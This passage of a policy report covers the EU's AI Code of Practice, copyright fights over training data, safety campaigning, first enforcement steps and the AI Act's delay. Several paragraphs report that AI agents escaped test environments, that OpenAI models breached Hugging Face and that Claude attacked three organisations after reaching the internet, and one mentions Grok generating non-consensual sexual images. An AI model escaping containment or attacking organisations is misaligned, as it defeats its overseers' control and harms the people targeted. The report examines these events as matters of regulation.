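The final Code moved part of the way back towards them. Signatories must list potential systemic risks, and fundamental rights are among the areas they have to consider, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says there are only four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company has to examine discrimination in depth only if its own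 analysis identifies it as a systemic risk, so Google and Microsoft got most of what they had asked for.

Copyright provoked even more resistance. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter. The early drafts asked signatories to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would "reverse the burden of proof", since companies would have to show that they had complied before anyone had accused them of anything. The March draft replaced several firm duties with "reasonable efforts". The final version kept some of these concessions and withdrew others:

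| | December 2024 draft | March 2025 draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory to assess | Optional | Mandatory only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No specific duty |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Proportionate technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

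The final Code also commits signatories to obey machine-readable opt-outs when they collect web pages, to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites, and to accept complaints from rightsholders. The companies won on third-party datasets, but the final text is firmer than the March draft on infringing output.

### Who signed

Companies that had signed the whole Code by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

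In February, five months before the final text existed, Meta had announced that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati take this as evidence that such decisions had little to do with the Code's content. They argue that the Commission had made American signatures the measure of success, so companies could weaken the text by threatening not to sign. In their view, companies also wanted to signal support for the US government, whose mission in Brussels had written against the Code too. The argument about leverage is convincing. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", and the drafters must have known this too. However, the Commission can make a code generally valid by a legal act, whether or not companies sign. Meta also remains bound by the Act itself, including the duty to assess systemic risks.

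### Creators and training data

Authors, publishers and musicians were fighting over an older law as well as the AI Act. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections. Companies may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. AI companies rely on this exception to train models. The AI Act requires them to have a copyright policy that respects these opt-outs and to produce a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office.

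In April 2025 a German initiative, Creators for Europe United, launched an open letter to Virkkunen that soon reached 10,000 signatures. According to Publishers Weekly, the letter demanded full transparency about every work used, adequate payment, consistent enforcement of copyright law, and a role for the creative industries in all rule-making on AI. On 20 May publishers, film-makers and musicians took a related campaign, "Stay True to the Act, Stay True to Culture", to an event in Parliament hosted by Brando Benifei and the Irish member Michael McNamara, where Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA spoke. Anne-Sylvie Bameule, who runs the French publisher Actes Sud, said the Commission's draft template offered "fake AI transparency" that would let companies keep stealing millions of books.

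The Commission issued the final template on 24 July. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources in general terms, and list the web domains they took the most content from, normally the top 10%. They do not have to list individual works. A newspaper may therefore learn that a company scraped its website, but a novelist whose book was in a larger collection will usually not find out that it was used. Nina George of the European Writers' Council had warned that without a list of titles, "we can neither file complaints nor check if opt-outs are respected".

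Her practical point is right, but the campaign's slogan overstates the legal case. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should protect trade secrets. Listing every work would go beyond what legislators agreed in 2023, so creators needed a new law, or at least a new instruction from Parliament, to require this.

On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution drafted by Voss, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It calls for an itemised list of all protected works that a company uses. If a company is not fully transparent, courts should presume that it used the claimant's work unless it can prove otherwise, and a company that loses such a case should pay the legal costs. The presumption would reverse the burden of proof, a change that Google and Microsoft had accused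 early drafts of the Code of making. Parliament also wants EU copyright law to apply to any model on sale in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and an EU agency to manage a register of opt-outs. It asked the Commission to examine payment for past use, but rejected a flat fee that would license everything at once.

Organisations of screen directors and screenwriters asked the Commission to act "without delay", according to Screen Daily, and composers also welcomed the vote. But the resolution is not binding, and the Commission has so far responded only with a call for evidence and a consultation that closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Creative Commons' response, *Key Issues* (2026), supports a register of opt-outs and a levy to fund openly available information, but opposes an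 individual right to payment and wants broader exceptions for research. On 1 December, Parliament's culture committee adopted its own recommendation on AI and culture by 21 votes with three abstentions, according to Schlinger's *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (2026).

The courts may matter more than any of this. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training are hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar examined them anyway and concluded that training under the text and data mining exception neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rightsholders. He was stricter about chatbots retrieving news articles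 to answer questions, which he considers an online use that press publishers' rights can cover. The Court need not follow him, but if it does, press publishers will have a stronger claim against chatbots, while authors who never opted out will probably need new legislation to be paid for training.

### Safety organisations and PauseAI

Safety organisations gained more from the Code than creators or rights groups did. Its safety chapter includes some of the outside auditing that they had failed to get into the Act. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies had resisted external evaluation, but less strongly than the copyright rules. Loss of control, which some companies had long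 treated as speculative, is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess.

The safety groups did not get everything they wanted. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the earlier versions' performance indicators, which would have made it easier to check whether a company was keeping its commitments. Companies still do most of the assessment themselves and decide how much risk to accept.

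Since then these organisations have concentrated on whether anyone can check what companies report. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market, but that agents act for long periods with little supervision and keep encountering new situations. It concludes that occasional oversight and heavy reliance on self-regulation will not be enough. Two of its three authors work for The Future Society.

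In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety organisation CeSIA made similar points in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the Commission to use its full range of powers, from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market, if companies' answers are unsatisfactory. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties now depend on companies' own declarations. They also ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Most of this would need money and political will more than new legislation.

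PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, wants to stop the development of more powerful AI systems. On 23 May that year it called a protest outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on AI risks and pause development until they were prepared. By February 2026 it had a more specific demand, that the EU start negotiating a global treaty to halt frontier AI at its current level until safety research had made demonstrable progress (PauseAI, 2026). The treaty would be enforced by monitoring computing power.

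The organisation took this demand to Parliament on 23 February. Russell told members that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, argued that the EU could lead without Washington, as it had on data protection, and that it had leverage because advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Afterwards, about 100 people demonstrated outside around a large black box representing the opacity of AI systems.

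The members who spoke were sympathetic. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech conservative, warned that something terrible might happen "if we don't regulate the pace of development". Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, went furthest, saying momentum was building towards a moratorium. Benifei agreed that loss of control was a real threat. But PauseAI's own account of the day, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes none of them promising to work for a treaty. Members who accept invitations to such events are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

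EU leaders have since moved closer to PauseAI's language. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), and the leaders of 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither proposal is a pause. The timing suggests that the leaders were responding less to the protests than to events that summer, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked real organisations.

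### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them on 24 August, when it sent providers a "Simple request for information", with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply with each of its chapters. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These could let rights groups and creators reach the regulator without an invitation to a workshop.

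In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

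It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers were already disputing its reach in October, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, since the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle", and both companies signed it. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so if the exemption applies, the Commission could not fine either company for what its agents did during those tests.

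## The delay of the AI Act, pressure from Washington and the Brussels effect

While experts were finishing the Code of Practice in mid-2025, companies and some governments began campaigning to postpone the Act itself. At a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, Poland suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. On 3 July more than 40 European chief executives asked the Commission in a letter for a two-year "clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They wanted it to cover the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due within a month. They argued that companies could not prepare properly while standards and guidelines were still missing. The executives ran companies such as Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral, which had already fought the rules for general-purpose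 AI in 2023. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which published the letter, is led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral.

The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also ruled out a pause or a grace period. The Commission kept to this for general-purpose models, and the duties took effect in August 2025. Its position on the high-risk rules was softer than Regnier suggested. Virkkunen had indicated that a delay there would depend on whether the standards were ready, according to Out-Law News, and another spokesperson said all options remained open for a coming package to simplify digital laws.

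The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The Commission also proposed abolishing companies' duties to ensure that their staff understood AI and to publicly register systems that they had exempted from the high-risk category.

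Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026, and the trilogue began the same day. The main dispute was over AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In April, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised industry leaders that he would try to free industrial AI from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket". A majority in Parliament wanted to remove these products from the Act's direct reach, but the member states had rejected any weakening for industrial AI, as Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the original Act, warned that the change would split one law into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The talks collapsed over this question on 28 April after 12 hours, according to Foo's *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down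 AI rules* (2026).

Negotiators tried again the following week and reached a deal early on 7 May. It replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates that the Commission cannot move.

| | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
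| Technical marking of AI-generated content by existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaching those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The eight original bans also stayed in force. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the standalone high-risk rules would have applied.

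Unlike the delay, the new law's changes to the rules for products have no end date. Machinery received the largest exemption. Makers of AI-powered machines now follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of the Act's high-risk requirements, and the Commission can later add AI safety requirements to that regulation. Medical devices and toys stayed under the Act, but the Commission may limit duties that overlap with the safety laws for those products. The new law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term excludes AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task.

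The nudifier ban, by contrast, made the Act stricter. The Commission had not proposed it, but Parliament and the governments took it up after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers tools built to make such images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they create such material on purpose.

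### Why the EU postponed the rules

The Commission explained the delay by pointing out that standards were late and many governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise the rules. Without standards, companies could still have complied, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter to the Commission, made the same complaint on behalf of smaller firms. Risk Management Magazine's *What Risk Managers Need to Know About the EU AI Act* (2026) estimates that most companies need 12 to 24 months to prepare, so a delay of a few months would have helped them little.

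Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) offers a different explanation. It compares the Commission's proposals with the requests of technology companies and their associations. DigitalEurope and CCIA, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, had each asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance appeared. Meta wanted a pause while legislators rewrote the law. Dot Europe, another industry association, asked to end registration for systems that providers judged harmless. Google wanted to let developers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, process sensitive personal data to detect bias. The Commission proposed a version of each of these measures except Meta's pause.

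The match is close, but it is weak evidence that lobbying caused the delay. The standards were late, which gave the Commission its own reason to delay, and European manufacturers, small firms and at least two governments also wanted more time. Lobbying probably affected the length of the delay more than the decision to delay. The chief executives had asked for 24 months on everything and got 16 for standalone systems, 12 for AI in products and none for general-purpose models.

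The Commission's proposal to abolish registration is better evidence of influence, because late standards cannot explain it. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that abolishing registration would have saved €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total. That is a tiny saving for losing a public record of which companies had exempted themselves. Parliament and the Council restored the duty in a simplified form, so the industry's gain lasted only until the trilogue. They also allowed the processing of sensitive data for bias detection only where "strictly necessary", and kept a weaker duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

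The machinery exemption is the clearest case of successful lobbying in the law. The Commission's proposal would not have amended the Machinery Regulation, and two weeks before the deal the governments were still resisting concessions. Siemens and ASML had called for the exemption, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, had earlier refused to sign a letter asking for a delay because he thought the letter did not go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. The companies had the support of Merz and a majority in Parliament, which probably mattered more than their own meetings in Brussels. They also had a reasonable argument, since without the exemption a machine maker would have had to comply with two safety laws for one product. The main winners were European manufacturers, which does not fit well with an account centred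 on American technology companies.

### Too much or too little

Rights groups objected most to the delay's lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt from many of those rules unless their makers change the systems significantly. Every month of delay therefore adds systems that may never have to comply. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) raised this problem before the deal. Trade unions joined digital rights groups in an open letter against the wider package in November 2025. The unions had a direct interest because the postponed rules cover, among other systems, software that selects, monitors or evaluates workers.

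Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the European consumer organisation BEUC said the deal created "dangerous loopholes", though it welcomed the return of registration. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticised the Commission for publishing no impact assessment, which the Commission had justified by saying the changes were technical. The think tank also objected that the Commission's estimates covered savings but not drawbacks, such as weaker enforcement or the money companies had already spent on preparing. This criticism is persuasive, because postponing protections for job applicants and welfare claimants is a political choice, and the Commission could have compared delays of different lengths.

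CCIA had the opposite complaint. It called the postponement the "bare minimum" and the deal a "missed opportunity", because companies had received little of the simplification they had heard so much about. DigitalEurope welcomed the machinery exemption but said medical device makers still faced two overlapping laws. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, considered the changes positive but too small to solve the structural problems of EU digital law. Trade associations rarely say they are satisfied when more negotiations are coming, and the Commission is already reviewing all its digital laws. Even so, CCIA's largest members had reason to be disappointed, because the rules for general-purpose models, which affect them most, were almost unchanged.

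### Pressure from Washington

The US government objected to the Act long before Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2022 the Biden administration sent a non-paper to the Commission and some European capitals. The administration wanted a narrower definition of AI and more case-by-case assessment of risk, and it opposed heavy duties for providers of general-purpose AI. A year later, US officials sent comments on Parliament's text. They warned that vague rules would favour large companies able to pay for compliance, and said the law should focus on risky uses of AI.

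The EU moved towards some of these positions. The final Act uses a definition close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. The filter for low-risk systems and the lack of compulsory outside testing also suited Washington. But European governments and companies wanted the same changes, and the EU went against the biggest American demand by imposing duties on model providers.

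The pressure became public under Trump. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. That same week the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the reason. The directive had been stuck for more than two years and industry disliked it, so the timing alone does not prove that American pressure caused the withdrawal.

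Later that month Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American companies, and he repeated the threat in August. He was mainly targeting digital taxes and the EU's competition and content rules for large platforms. The most direct intervention on AI came in April, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway, and most of the leading American developers signed it.

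Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl credit the delay to a year-long campaign by the technology companies and the Trump administration. Their article quotes requests from the companies but none from the administration. The choice of which rules to delay also counts against a large American role. Washington had complained most specifically about the rules for general-purpose AI, which took effect on time. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, on which European companies and governments were pressing hardest. American threats may still have made officials keener to look friendly to business, but nobody outside the Commission can measure that. The proposal did not satisfy Washington. Days after its publication, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came to Brussels and linked relief from steel tariffs to further changes in EU digital rules.

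In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The EU waited for a better moment to push for a global agreement. It renewed its efforts after voters' worries about AI and data centres helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen said Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. She has reason for caution because, although Congress can pass AI laws and hold hearings, the president negotiates treaties, and Trump remains in office until January 2029.

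### Does the AI Act shape rules elsewhere?

Both American hostility and European pride rest partly on the idea that EU rules spread. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. By her account, companies adopt an EU rule worldwide under five conditions:

- The EU market is too large to abandon.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce the rule.
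- The rule is stricter than those of other countries.
- Companies cannot escape it by moving, because it protects consumers who stay where they are.
- Making one version of a product for Europe and another for everyone else is too expensive or impossible.

The Brussels effect is called *de facto* when companies comply worldwide for these reasons, and *de jure* when other states copy the law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both from the Act's direct reach over foreign companies that sell in the EU. Such a company is obeying the law when it changes its European product, and it shows a Brussels effect only if it makes the same change elsewhere without being required to.

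In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to the Commission's original proposal and tentatively predicted both effects for parts of it. They expected companies to comply worldwide for medical devices, some systems that manage workers and some legal technology. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies already adapt to local markets. Much would depend on how early in development a company had to split its product into two versions, because maintaining both from the start is expensive. They also thought developers of foundation models might build in some EU requirements so that their customers' products would comply. They expected the law to be copied mainly by countries that trade heavily with the EU, and more by China than by the United States.

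Data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation give only weak support to the prediction about companies. In a sample of 2,973 companies, 13% had an AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. Of the companies citing it, 47% were based outside the EU, according to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. That is about 95 companies, or 3% of the sample. Hajdari writes that such companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many do if they sell AI in Europe. Citing the Act in a governance report also doesn't show how a company treats customers in Brazil or Japan.

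Other evidence is less favorable to the theory. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use terms from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but that only Mistral referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is a weak test, because privacy policies are unlikely to mention product safety rules. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article arguing for a revival, concedes that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. Companies can do this easily with software by turning on a feature or label only for European users.

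Companies can also delay products in the EU or withhold them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, studied 375 language models and found that 11% reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays and that there was no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Most models still arrived on time, so the EU market remains attractive, but the Commission could not yet fine model providers during the period studied.

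The Brussels effect is most plausible for duties that apply to the model itself. A developer normally trains one large model for the whole world and cannot easily limit tests for dangerous abilities to Europe. When OpenAI publishes a training data summary to comply with the Act, readers in every country can use it. The Code's safety chapter works similarly, but several developers had published safety policies before the Code existed, so not all of their current practice is due to the EU.

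Other countries have copied the Act's structure more readily than its bans and penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But it has no list of banned practices, its maximum fine is about €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam adopted a law with risk categories in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate passed a similar bill in December 2024. Privacy Laws & Business also counts Chile's bill as an imitation of the Act. Japan, by contrast, chose a law without penalties, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025.

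The prediction about China has not come true so far. China still issues rules on particular subjects, such as labels for AI-generated content, instead of one general law. The United States has no comprehensive federal law either, but California now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements resemble the EU Code, though California had been debating its own proposals since early 2024.

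Some researchers doubt that other countries should copy the Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) predicts that it will influence developing countries much as the GDPR did, but cites critics who worry that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce them. A government with few technical experts could pass a law like the AI Act and be unable to apply it. Even the EU has had difficulty finding staff for the AI Office, which suggests that the problem is serious.

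The delay weakens two of Bradford's conditions, that rules be strict and that regulators be able to enforce them. The postponed rules do not yet apply, and regulators have had little chance to show that they can enforce them. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish think tank Funcas, argued that postponing key parts of the Act would weaken the EU. It counts the EU's influence over global standards among Europe's core strengths in digital policy. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Politico declared the Brussels effect over when the Commission made its proposal.

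That verdict is premature because the postponed EU rules include those for medical devices and worker management systems, where Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide compliance most likely. Nobody can test their prediction before December 2027 at the earliest. Meanwhile, other governments have to decide without European experience to learn from. South Korea's duties for high-impact systems took effect almost two years before similar EU rules are due to apply.
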